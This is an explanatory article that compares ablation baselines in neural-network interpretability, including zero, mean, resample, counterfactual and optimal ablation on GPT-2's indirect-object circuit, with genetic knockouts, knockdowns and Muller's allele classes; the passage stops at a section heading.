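# Ablation baselines and graded interventions in neural networks, compared with gene knockouts, knockdowns and hypomorphs

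## What do ablations in neural networks and loss-of-function experiments in genetics have in common?

In an ablation, a researcher replaces the output of one part of a neural network with some other value while the network runs, then measures how the network's behaviour changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their answers, use ablations to find the parts that matter for a given behaviour. Geneticists have run similar experiments for much longer. In a loss-of-function experiment, they delete a gene or lower its activity and observe what happens to the organism.

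In both fields, the experimenter has to choose how to remove the part. The later layers of a network still require input, so a researcher must replace the part's output with something else, such as zeros, an average, or the output from a different input. Researchers in both fields can also weaken the part instead of removing it. A geneticist can delete a gene (a knockout), reduce the amount of its product (a knockdown), or study a mutant version that still partly works (a hypomorph). These choices affect what the experiment can show, and geneticists have had longer to develop terms for them.

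### A network as a running sum

A language model takes a text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a score for every token that could come next. One run of this computation is called a forward pass, and the intermediate numbers it produces are called activations. Activations change with every input, whereas the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once training ends.

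GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, is a transformer with 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it assigns weights to the tokens so far and copies a transformed mix of information from those tokens to the current position. Researchers say a head "attends" to the tokens with high weights. An MLP block processes each position separately through a layer of neurons.

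Neither overwrites what came before. Every head and every MLP block adds its output to a vector that runs through the whole network, the residual stream. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, write the stream entering layer $i$ as $x_i$ and the output of head $j$ in that layer as $h_{i,j}(x_i)$. The attention heads then turn $x_i$ into

$$x_i + \sum_{j} h_{i,j}(x_i)$$

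and the MLP block adds its own term afterwards. At the end a normalisation step and one last matrix convert the stream into the scores, which the field calls logits, and a standard formula converts logits into probabilities.

Ablating head $k$ changes one term of the sum:

$$x_i + \sum_{j \neq k} h_{i,j}(x_i) + b$$

Here $b$ is the baseline, the value that replaces the head's output. The network then computes everything downstream as usual from the altered sum. The same method works for any component, meaning any part whose output a researcher can replace: a neuron, a head, an MLP block, a whole layer, or a direction in activation space.

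Causal theory distinguishes hard interventions from soft ones. In *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), a hard intervention sets a variable to a constant, and a soft intervention replaces the rule that computes the variable with a different rule, which may still depend on the rest of the system. Setting an attention head's output to a fixed vector is a hard intervention, while halving the output is a soft one because the result still varies with the input.

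### The running example: Mary, John and three heads

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). One simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

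Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, which they generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The probability of the right name averaged only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference compares only the two names. Another advantage is that one can measure each head's contribution to it in transformers without MLP blocks. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the logits in these models are, up to a rescaling, a sum of terms from the individual heads plus one from the current token.

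Wang and colleagues tested heads one at a time to find those that act directly on the logits. They replaced each head's output with its output on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, and let the swap affect only the direct path from that head to the logits. The swap sharply lowered the logit difference for three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero). At the last position, these name-mover heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the token "Mary", and they raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. In a separate check of this copying, the input name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

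The name movers are the last step of a circuit of 26 heads. Earlier heads detect that "John" occurs twice and steer the name movers away from it. Two further heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the name they attend to, so swapping out their output *raised* the logit difference.

### Genes, alleles and knockouts

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell can copy into RNA. For most of the genes discussed here, the cell then translates the RNA into a protein. Expression means this process or the amount of product it makes. An allele is one version of a gene. Flies, mice and people carry two copies of most genes, and an individual is homozygous for a gene if both copies are the same allele and heterozygous if they differ. The phenotype is what an observer can see or measure, such as eye colour, leg shape or survival.

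El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, define a knockout as a genetic perturbation that aims to ablate gene function, and a knockdown as a perturbation of DNA, RNA or protein that reduces the amount of functional RNA or protein. In *Causal Discovery for Gene Regulatory Network Prediction* (2023), a knockout forces expression to zero, typically by deleting the gene from the genome, while a knockdown shifts expression away from its normal level without silencing the gene entirely. A common way to produce a knockdown is RNA interference, in which double-stranded RNA matching the target gene causes the cell to destroy that gene's transcripts.

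The word "aims" in the first definition matters because a mutation that looks as if it should destroy a gene may still leave some function. Geneticists have a test for this that goes back to Hermann Muller.

### Muller's five classes and the dosage test

*Actually, what is a gain-of-function mutation?* (Warnecke, 2026) recounts how Muller, after he and others had spent years irradiating fruit flies with X-rays and cataloguing the mutants, proposed in 1932 to sort mutations by how they relate to the normal gene. A hypomorph does what the normal allele does, but more weakly. Muller's examples were *apricot* and *eosin* flies, whose eyes are less red than normal, and extra copies of the mutant gene made the colour stronger. An amorph does nothing, a hypermorph does more than the normal allele, an antimorph works against it, and a neomorph does something new, like the *Bar* mutation, which rearranges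 the facets of the eye into a strip. Geneticists today more often call hypomorphs partial loss of function and amorphs full loss of function, group hypermorphs and neomorphs together as gain of function, and call antimorphs dominant negative.

Geneticists tell the classes apart by varying gene dosage. They keep the mutant allele on one chromosome and compare the effects of having a second mutant copy, a normal copy, or a deletion that removes the gene on the other. (They say that the allele is "over" whatever is on the other chromosome.) As a simplification, we can assume that a normal copy contributes one unit of activity, a mutant copy contributes $h$ units, and the contributions of the two chromosomes add up.

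| Class | One mutant copy contributes | What the crosses show |
|---|---|---|
| Amorph | nothing ($h = 0$) | as severe over itself as over a deletion |
| Hypomorph | less than normal ($0 < h < 1$) | more severe over a deletion than over itself; mild or invisible over a normal copy |
| Hypermorph | more than normal ($h > 1$) | more severe over a normal copy than over a deletion |
| Antimorph | the opposite of normal ($h < 0$) | more severe over itself than over a deletion; a normal copy helps |
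| Neomorph | something off this scale | the same over a deletion as over a normal copy |

The first two rows matter most for loss of function. A fly with two mutant copies has activity $2h$, and a fly with one mutant copy over a deletion has $h$. If $h$ is zero, both flies have no activity and look alike. If $h$ is above zero, the fly with the deletion has half as much activity as the other and a more severe phenotype.

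Loveall and Deitcher (2010), in *The essential role of bursicon during Drosophila development*, used this to overturn an accepted classification. The gene *rickets* codes for the receptor of a hormone that hardens a fly's outer layer. Geneticists had classified two of its alleles as complete nulls, based on deletions that removed only part of the gene. Loveall and Deitcher used a deletion that removes all of it. In flies with two copies of the first allele, 5.3% of legs were severely kinked and 73.3% were normal. In flies with one copy of that allele and one of the deletion, every leg was severely kinked, so the allele retained some function.

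The result depended on the choice of trait, because a test for remaining function needs a phenotype that can still get worse. These flies also fail to expand their wings, but they fail completely in both conditions, so the wings could not reveal any remaining function.

The same logic applies to survival. Nash and Janca (1983), in *Hypomorphic Lethal Mutations and Their Implications*, studied a small region of the fly's X chromosome and found that a third of the mutations that were lethal as a single copy let flies with two copies live. They explain this by a threshold of gene activity that a fly needs to survive, which two weak copies reach but one does not. Kurihara, Komatsu and colleagues (2020), in *Loss of Histone Locus Bodies in the Mature Hemocytes*, used a known amorph of the gene *mxc* in place of the deletion. They found that the blood-forming organ of larvae was 4.4 times normal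 size with two copies of a mutant allele, and 7.8 times with one copy paired with the amorph. Larvae with only the amorph died in their first stage, before any overgrowth appeared, which is one reason to study partial loss.

Antimorphic mutations are unusual because they do more harm than losing the gene product entirely. *Mutations in Conserved Residues of the C. elegans microRNA Argonaute ALG-1* reports two such alleles. Worms with one mutant copy and one null copy developed worse than worms without any ALG-1 protein, perhaps because the defective protein interferes with a related protein that could otherwise partly compensate.

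### The inference, and what it takes for granted

Researchers in both fields remove a part and, if the behaviour changes, conclude that the part contributed to it. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) states that a neuron is causally important for a task if ablating it significantly harms performance on that task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) goes further and suggests that degraded performance after ablation is a reasonable *definition* of importance.

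Experimenters who make this argument assume, often without saying so, that the treatment did nothing except remove the part. The gene *rickets* shows how this assumption can matter. Loveall and Deitcher first noticed that RNA interference against the gene killed flies, while the supposed null mutants lived. Either the interference was doing damage elsewhere, or the mutants were not null. The deletion test showed that the mutants were not null, but it did not rule out that the interference was also doing damage elsewhere.

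Defects in a mutant can also come from something other than the mutation under study. *Genetic dissection of the Transcription Factor code*, a study of fly muscles, reports that embryos with two copies of a mutant *eya* allele had a strong defect in muscle cell fusion, but embryos with one copy of the allele and a deletion spanning *eya* on the other chromosome did not. A second mutation elsewhere on the chromosome carrying the allele probably caused the defect. Using a deletion can introduce side effects as well. A deletion affects a run of neighbouring genes, as *Effects of Gene Dose, Chromatin, and Network Topology on Expression* explains, and halving the dose of a neighbour can interact with the mutation under study.

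Olsson and colleagues describe how the premise could fail in neural networks. The neurons in an MLP block work around a certain average input, and an earlier head may happen to supply part of it. Removing the head may shift that average and so "break" the neurons, even if the head had no meaningful role. A researcher who measured the resulting damage would be wrong to conclude that the head mattered.

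The reverse argument, that a component contributes nothing if removing it changes nothing, is even weaker. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. Gene knockouts can go unnoticed for similar reasons.

Saying that a component "contributed" is not very informative until the behaviour being measured is specified. Olsson and colleagues scored in-context learning, roughly how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones, and found that ablating most heads other than the ones they were looking for *increased* it. The ablations had damaged ordinary prediction, which left more for in-context learning to do. Warnecke describes the same problem in genetics. One mutation in the ion channel TRPV4 counts as gain of function because more ions flow through, yet it loosens a latch that normally favours the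 closed state. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 can be misread in the same way, since losing them improves the score. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that single neurons often encode information about several concepts, so a deficit after ablation is not enough by itself to show what the neuron represents.

### Borrowed words

Neural network research already uses some genetic vocabulary. Wang and colleagues call their basic operation a knockout, and *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) uses the same word for its own, which replaces activations with zero or a mean. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) treats "ablation" and "knockout" as synonyms. Olsson and colleagues put "knock out" in quotation marks when they remove heads from small models, but take their biological comparison from neuroscience, where researchers study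 patients with brain injuries or disturb brain function in animals.

*Mutagenesis screen to map the functions of parameters of Large Language Models* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) borrows most thoroughly from genetics. Hu and colleagues divided the weight matrices of the language models Llama2-7b and Zephyr into 64-by-64 blocks, and set each block to zero or to the largest or smallest value in its matrix. They call a changed output a phenotype, and an edit that changes nothing a silent mutation. Their edits resemble mutant alleles more than an ablation does, because the altered weights stay altered for every input. But most of the edits, those that set a block to the maximum or minimum, do not resemble loss of function. In most cases these edits produced phenotypes several orders of magnitude more often than zeroing did, and the analysis concentrates on them.

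The table below matches terms used for neural network ablations with terms from genetics. Removal strength, α, is how far a researcher moves an output towards the baseline, from 0 (intact) to 1 (full ablation). Rows marked "analogy" are comparisons for orientation, not established usage.

| Genetics | Neural networks | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| gene | component | analogy |
| allele | a version of the weights | close to Hu and colleagues |
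| expression level | size of a component's output | analogy |
| phenotype | behaviour, such as the logit difference | Hu and colleagues use the word |
| knockout | full ablation (α = 1) | common in circuit papers |
| knockdown, hypomorph | partial ablation (α between 0 and 1) | analogy |
| hypermorph | amplified output (α below 0) | analogy |
| antimorph | output pushed past the baseline (α above 1) | analogy |
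| neomorph | a baseline that inserts misleading information | analogy |
| off-target effect | damage that does not come from losing the component | analogy |

One difference between ablations and gene knockouts is when the loss occurs. A knockout animal usually develops without the gene from the start, whereas GPT-2 small is trained with all its attention heads and loses one only for a single run. In this respect, an ablation is closer to a sudden knockdown in an adult.

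Muller's test has no direct counterpart in neural networks. A geneticist varies the second copy of a gene to find out how much function the first retains, but a network has only one head 9.9. Interpretability researchers don't need a second copy, since they choose α and the baseline themselves and know the exact values. But they don't know in advance whether the baseline acts as an amorph. Replacing a name mover's output with its average over many sentences removes the particular name, but as Wang and colleagues note, the average can still carry the information that the head is outputting *a* name. By Muller's standards, this ablation therefore looks more like a hypomorph than an amorph.

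## What does each replacement value remove, and what does it put in its place?

Replacing a name mover head's output with its average leaves some information in place. Other baselines also leave or add something, because later layers process the replacement as they would a normal output. To compare baselines, we need to know what each one removes and adds.

Let $a(x)$ be the component's output on input $x$, and $M(x)$ the model's prediction. $M(x; b)$ is the prediction when we replace the component's output with the baseline $b$. $D$ is the reference distribution, the set of inputs we use to compute averages and substitute outputs.

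### The baselines and their formulas

**Zero ablation** sets $b = 0$. **Mean ablation** sets $b$ to the component's average output, $\mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}[a(X')]$. **Resample ablation** sets $b$ to the component's output on another randomly drawn input, $a(X')$ with $X' \sim D$.

**Counterfactual ablation** takes the replacement value from a chosen input instead of a random one. A rule $\pi$ turns each input into a matched partner that differs only in the detail under study, and the baseline is $b = a(\pi(x))$. For IOI, the partner can be the same sentence with three unrelated names, which has no right answer. Other work, such as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), uses partners with a different right answer. The partner with three unrelated names removes a name mover's boost to "Mary", while a partner whose answer is "John" replaces it with a boost to "John".

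**Counterfactual-mean ablation** averages the activation over the partners: $b = \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}[a(\pi(X'))]$. Wang and colleagues' "mean ablation" is this method, because they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They computed a separate average for each sentence template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

**Optimal ablation**, which Li and Janson (2024) proposed in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, uses the constant that does the least damage:

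$$b^* = \arg\min_b \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(X; b),\, M(X)\big)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated prediction is from the intact one. For language models, Li and Janson use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. No formula gives $b^*$ directly, so they start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, in small steps that lower the loss. For an attention head, they search only among vectors the head could output.

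*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fits the constant in much the same way, taking up to 1,000 steps and stopping early when the loss on held-out data no longer improves. But it measures loss against the correct answers instead of the intact model's predictions. An ablated model can therefore have a lower loss than the intact one, which would be impossible if the intact model's predictions were the target.

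**Gaussian noising** adds a random vector from a normal distribution to the original output, $b = a(x) + \varepsilon$, so that output is still part of the sum.

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input, and partial otherwise. Zero, mean, resample, counterfactual-mean and optimal ablation, as defined above, are total. Noising is partial. Counterfactual ablation is also partial, because the partner sentence has the same template, place and object as the original. Strictly, the per-template averages of Wang and colleagues are partial too, because the baseline depends on the sentence's template.

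### The average and the deviation

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), who study attention heads in reasoning models in *Thinking Sparks!*, split a head's output into two parts:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

A component's output on input $x$ is $\mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is its average output over the reference distribution and $\delta(x)$ is the deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. The other baselines can be described using the same split.

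| Baseline | Value put in | The average μ | The deviation δ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | $0$ | goes | goes |
| mean | $\mu$ | stays | goes |
| resample | $\mu + \delta(x')$ | stays | gives way to another input's deviation |
| counterfactual | $\mu + \delta(\pi(x))$ | stays | gives way to the partner's, which may share much with it |
| counterfactual mean | average over partners | gives way to the partners' average | goes |
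| optimal | $b^*$ | gives way to a fitted constant | goes |
| Gaussian noise | $\mu + \delta(x) + \varepsilon$ | stays | stays, with noise on top |

Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average output $\mu$ as a built-in offset. In an attention head, part of this offset comes directly from the learned parameters. The attention weights at each position sum to one, so a constant term in what the head copies adds the same vector to its output on every input.

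When $\mu$ is close to zero, zero and mean ablation are nearly the same. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that average activations are around $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ in several models, including Llama and Mistral, but often differ clearly from zero in GPT-2.

$\mu$ depends on the reference distribution. If every text in it is Python code, $\mu$ includes the information that the text is Python, so mean ablation leaves that information in place. For this reason, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names. In ordinary IOI sentences one name always occurs twice, so averaging over them would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task.

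A suitable reference distribution isn't always available. Park and colleagues found it hard to build one for mathematics problems because the prompts vary widely in length, content and stage of reasoning. They used zero ablation instead, and describe it as an intentionally aggressive test of what happens when a group of heads is completely off.

The split also shows how far each baseline moves the output. If $V$ is the average squared length of $\delta(x)$, the average squared distance between the original output and its replacement is

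- $V$ for mean ablation,
- $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + V$ for zero ablation,
- $2V$ for resample ablation, which takes out one deviation and puts in another, independent one.

Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant replacement if everything downstream is linear and we measure damage as squared error. But networks are highly nonlinear, and a small change to an output can do more damage than a large one.

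### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. In deletion, the later layers lose information about the input that they would have used. In spoofing, the replacement inserts misleading information.

Spoofing takes two forms. In the first, which we call wrong-input spoofing, the model treats $x$ as if it were some other input $x'$. In off-distribution spoofing, the replacement conflicts with the information other components carry about $x$, which puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Training did not shape the model's behaviour in that state, so the output can be almost anything.

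Li and Janson illustrate the difference between deletion and wrong-input spoofing with a classifier that has two possible inputs and depends entirely on one component to tell them apart. It gives the first label probability 1 on $x$ and the second label probability 1 on $x'$. If the component's information disappears, a sensible classifier gives each label probability 0.5, and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's output for $x'$ while the classifier processes $x$, the classifier loses the same information but gives the right label probability 0, and the loss is infinite.

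The measure of behaviour affects how much spoofing an experiment detects. Suppose a researcher replaces the output of name mover 9.9 with its output on a sentence whose answer is "Alice". The head now raises the score of "Alice", which has little direct effect on the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" but would change a loss computed over all possible next tokens. If the replacement comes from a sentence whose answer is "John", the logit difference falls further than it would if the head only stopped raising the score of "Mary".

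An off-distribution state doesn't always involve spoofing. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer nearly determine the value of any one neuron, so almost any replacement produces a combination of values that the network would not produce by itself. This does no harm if the later layers respond to the replacement as they would have to the original. Conversely, wrong-input spoofing can happen with natural values.

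*Causal scrubbing*, which presents a method for testing explanations of how a network works, argues in its appendix for resampling over zero and mean ablation. One reason is that the average of plausible activations may not itself be plausible. For example, the mean of points spread evenly around a ring is at the centre, not on the ring. The appendix describes a model that predicts a number. One of its modules is irrelevant to the data at hand, but setting that module's output to its mean happens to raise the prediction. Mean ablation therefore makes the module look useful if the model's predictions were already too high, and harmful if they were too low.

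Resampling avoids this problem because it inserts only values that the component produces. However, each value carries information about another input, so resampling is prone to wrong-input spoofing.

### Why optimal ablation has the smallest loss gap

The loss gap is the ablated model's loss minus the intact model's loss. When we measure loss as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's predictions and the intact model's predictions, the intact model's loss is zero, so the gap equals the ablated model's loss. Li and Janson prove that no total ablation has a smaller gap than optimal ablation.

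Let $g(b)$ be the average loss when every input gets the same replacement $b$:

$$g(b) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(X; b),\, M(X)\big)$$

By definition, $b^*$ minimises $g$, so $g(b^*) \le g(b)$ for every $b$. Now take any total ablation and call its replacement $B$. $B$ may be a constant, as in mean ablation, or random, as in resampling. We can compute its gap by first averaging over inputs for a given value of $B$, and then averaging over the values of $B$:

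$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_B\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}(M(X; B), M(X)) \,\big|\, B\,\big]\Big] = \mathbb{E}_B\big[g(B)\big] \;\ge\; g(b^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}$$

The second equality requires $B$ to be independent of $X$, so that the inputs still follow $D$ once we know the value of $B$. The inequality holds because an average cannot be smaller than the smallest value of $g$. The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation or noising, because their replacements depend on the input.

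Every total ablation removes all the information that the component carried about the input. So if one total ablation does more damage than another, the lost information cannot explain the difference. Li and Janson conclude that the excess gap, $\Delta - \Delta_{\text{opt}}$, comes entirely from spoofing. For the median component in their IOI measurements on GPT-2 small, $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ was about a third or less of the gap from zero, mean or resample ablation.

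$\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ can still include effects other than deletion. If a component normally carries strong and exact information, it may have no neutral value to output, in which case even the best constant will pass some false information to the rest of the model.

Li and Janson acknowledge that a fitted constant may also make a component look less important than it is, by activating a mechanism that the model did not previously use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because many dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. But GPT-2 small has such mechanisms even for IOI, in the heads that take over when the name movers are ablated.

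### Two worked examples

Two toy components show how these effects combine. Each outputs one number, which a readout turns into the model's answer. The loss is the squared difference between the model's answers with and without the ablation.

1. The component outputs 9 or 11, equally often. The readout returns its input if that is 8 or more, and returns 30 otherwise.
2. The component outputs −5 or 5, equally often. The readout returns its input, except that it returns 20 for anything strictly between −2 and 2.

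Zero ablation in the first example makes the readout return 30. The intact answer was 9 or 11, so the error is 21 or 19. The squared errors are 441 and 361, which average 401.

With squared error, we can separate deletion from spoofing exactly. Suppose that the intact answers have mean $m$ and variance $V$, and that the ablated model always answers $r$. Its average loss is

$$V + (r - m)^2$$

The first term is the loss from not knowing the input, since no answer chosen without knowing it can do better than $V$. The second term is the extra loss from the answer the baseline produces. For resampling, we average the second term over the possible draws. The variance is 1 in the first example and 25 in the second.

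| Baseline | Example 1: value put in | Answer | Loss | Example 2: value put in | Answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | 30 | 1 + 400 = 401 | 0 | 20 | 25 + 400 = 425 |
| mean | 10 | 10 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 | 20 | 25 + 400 = 425 |
| resample | 9 or 11 | 9 or 11 | 1 + 1 = 2 | −5 or 5 | −5 or 5 | 25 + 25 = 50 |
| optimal | 10 | 10 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 (or −2) | 2 (or −2) | 25 + 4 = 29 |

Among the baselines that need no fitting, the mean is mildest in the first example and resampling in the second. Optimal ablation is at least as mild in both, but it needs a different constant for each.

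*Beyond Importance* (2026), which compares several ways of measuring what components contribute, describes mean ablation as the standard way to remove a component without distributional shock, and as avoiding that shock "by construction". The second example shows that this isn't guaranteed. The component's mean output is 0, which lies in a gap where its actual outputs never fall, so mean ablation is identical to zero ablation and does the same damage.

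In the second example, the component also never produces the optimal value, 2, yet inserting it does less damage than resampling, which inserts only natural values. All of the extra damage under resampling comes from wrong-input spoofing, because half of the time the readout receives the other input's value and is off by 10.

Optimal ablation still has an excess of 4 here because no replacement value makes the readout return 0, which would be the best answer without knowing the input. A researcher might also fail to find the optimum, because the loss is 425 everywhere between −2 and 2 and gradient descent that starts at the mean has no slope to follow. The loss is rarely this flat in real networks, but the search can still miss the best constant.

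Partial ablations can give a loss above or below the optimum. If each input's counterfactual partner is the other input, the replacement is always wrong, and the losses are 4 and 100, twice those of resampling. In the first example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a loss of only 0.01, well below the optimum of 1, because nearly all the information survives. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the loss rises to about 5, because the noise pushes a 9 below 8 about 2% of the time, and the readout then returns 30.

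### Is a zero activation like a null allele?

Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, which later layers still process as a signal, like any other number. This distinguishes it from a gene knockout, which seems to be its closest counterpart because both set something to zero. When a null allele leaves a cell without a protein, the protein is physically absent, and its amount cannot fall any lower.

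We can see this by rewriting the first example. Let the component output −1 or 1 instead of 9 or 11, and let the readout add 10 before it does anything else. The model gives the same answer as before on every input, but the loss under zero ablation is now 1 instead of 401. The losses under mean, resample and optimal ablation don't change. We can do the same in a transformer by moving a constant from a head's output into the bias of its layer, which doesn't change any prediction. We can't do this with a protein, because zero molecules always means that none is present.

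Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make a related point in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false, using pairs of statements that differ only in the fact asserted. For a neuron that outputs $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, they place any replacement $b$ on a scale:

$$\lambda(b) = \frac{2\,(m - b)}{a(x') - a(x)}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}$$

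The neuron's own value has a dose of $\lambda = 1$, the midpoint of the pair has 0, and the partner's value has −1. The dose from zero ablation depends on the data. In our first example, it is 10 for the input with output 9, because 0 lies on the same side of the midpoint as 9 and ten times as far away. On this scale, zeroing the neuron amplifies its signal tenfold for that input, and both reverses and amplifies it tenfold for the other.

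Ahmad and colleagues find that mean ablation is close to neutral on average but not for every pair, and that pairs whose two outputs are close together can get large doses. With resampling, the dose depends on the randomly drawn input.

However, a dose of 0 can still do damage. In our second example, zero ablation has a dose of exactly 0, but the damage is 425. The scale measures how much of the contrast between two inputs remains, not whether the network ever produces the replacement value.

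Zero comes closer to a real absence in networks trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training so that the network learns to work without them. Li and Janson note that zero can then act as a neutral signal that the component carries no information. But retraining a model with dropout changes the model under study and encourages many components to share the same work. *Causal scrubbing* gives a hypothetical case in which a network normally uses modules 1 and 2, but has learned to use module 3 when dropout removes module 2. Zeroing module 2 triggers the switch to module 3, which makes module 2 look irrelevant. Resampling module 2 does not trigger the switch, so performance drops.

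### What fly embryos show about absent and constant signals

The absence of a gene product can also act as a signal. The mother supplies a fly egg with three proteins, Bicoid, Hunchback and Capicua, whose amounts vary from head to tail, and cells develop according to the levels around them. In *Maternal patterning in early Drosophila embryos*, Wieschaus (2026) made these levels the same along the whole embryo.

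Embryos with no Bicoid and high levels of Hunchback and Capicua throughout had the same gene activity everywhere, matching what is normally found 53% of the way from head to tail. Lowering the mother's contribution of Hunchback moved the match to 62%, and eliminating it moved the match to 69%. Reducing Capicua to 15% of its normal level with a hypomorphic allele moved the match to 85%.

The cells therefore responded to missing proteins much as they would to being at a particular place in the body. In the terms used for networks, this is wrong-input spoofing, with position in the embryo as the input. So a null allele isn't always neutral either. But unlike a zero activation, which can fall anywhere relative to the component's usual values, an absent protein is always at the lowest possible level, and cells near the tail normally have close to that level of a protein like Bicoid.

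Mean ablation is closer to a genetic change that holds a gene's product at a constant level. Hannon, Blythe and Wieschaus (2017), in *Concentration dependent chromatin states induced by the bicoid morphogen gradient*, engineered flies whose embryos had the same amount of Bicoid everywhere. They made three versions, with the levels normally found about 65%, 45% and 25% of the way from head to tail.

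- At the lowest level, embryos had a normal tail end and all their abdominal segments, but no head or thorax.
- At the middle level, the front-most part of the abdomen appeared at both ends.
- At the highest level, almost the only recognisable structures were mouthparts.

These embryos still had Bicoid, but its level no longer depended on position, so they had lost $\delta$ and kept a constant. A null mutant loses both. Hannon and colleagues didn't try to match the average level, so their embryos correspond to constant baselines in general. The three outcomes show that the constant's value can matter a lot.

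The levels of other proteins also affected what Bicoid appeared to do. When Wieschaus left Bicoid as the only graded signal and kept Hunchback high everywhere, embryos formed a head and thorax and sometimes a small patch of abdomen. With less Hunchback from the mother, they also formed five normal abdominal segments, and with none they formed six. The same issue arises when researchers ablate everything outside a proposed circuit to see what the circuit can do alone, as Wang and colleagues did, because the circuit has to work with the baseline values given to the ablated components.

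When the inserted signal supports a rival answer, such as "John" in place of "Mary", wrong-input spoofing resembles Muller's antimorph, an allele that works against the normal gene. Ahmad and colleagues' scale matches the allele contributions used earlier for Muller's test, with 1 for normal, 0 for none and below 0 for opposed. Off-distribution spoofing is more like a neomorph, because the replacement produces behaviour, such as the answer of 30 in the first example, that neither the intact component nor its loss would explain.

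Baselines don't match the mutant classes exactly. A name mover that receives another input's signal and promotes "Alice" in a sentence about Mary and John is doing something new rather than opposing the right answer, so it looks more like a neomorph. The same baseline can also fall into different classes on different inputs. In the toy examples, resampling does no harm if it draws the right value, but otherwise it supports the wrong answer.

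## How much does the baseline change which components look important?

In the last section's toy examples, ablating the same component gave a loss of 1 with one baseline and 401 with another, but those components had unusually abrupt readouts. In trained networks, the choice of baseline sometimes matters about as much and sometimes hardly at all, depending on the model, how much of it the researcher ablates, and what they compare.

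A baseline can change the size of the effects, the ranking of the components, or the conclusion a researcher draws, and one of these can change without the others. If zero ablation tripled the damage from every head, the ranking would stay the same. If some heads in the middle of the ranking swapped places, the claim that the name movers matter most would still hold. But a conclusion that rests on a small difference may no longer hold after a small change in the effects.

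### Six baselines on the IOI task

Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time on the IOI task, using six baselines. For each baseline, they ranked the components by loss gap and computed the rank correlation with the ranking from counterfactual ablation. This correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated.

| Baseline | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal gap as a share of this baseline's gap (median component) |
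|---|---|---|
| zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| counterfactual mean | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

The last column compares the amount of damage each method did. For the median component, zero ablation did nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, resampling five to six times as much, and mean ablation three times as much.

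Mean ablation and resampling show how size and ranking can come apart. Their rankings agree equally well with the counterfactual one, but the gaps from resampling are roughly twice as large. A factor of two is what we would expect if damage grew with the squared distance from the original output, which is on average twice as large for resampling. (The two rankings could still differ from each other, since each can depart from the counterfactual ranking in its own way.)

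Zero ablation changes the ranking of components as well as the sizes of their effects. Its results have a correlation of only 0.590 with those of counterfactual ablation, so a researcher who used it to pick the top twenty components for closer study would probably get a noticeably different list.

It is less clear which list would be better. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best of the older measures of deletion, because the partner sentence shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement seldom conflicts with the information other components carry. If they are right, the 0.907 is evidence for optimal ablation. But a counterfactual replacement also preserves what the two sentences share. A component that conveys only the sentence template would rank near the bottom under counterfactual ablation, but could rank high under any baseline that also removes the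 template. Part of the disagreement may therefore arise because the baselines remove different information, in which case neither ranking is mistaken.

### Zero and mean ablation in GPT-2 and in newer models

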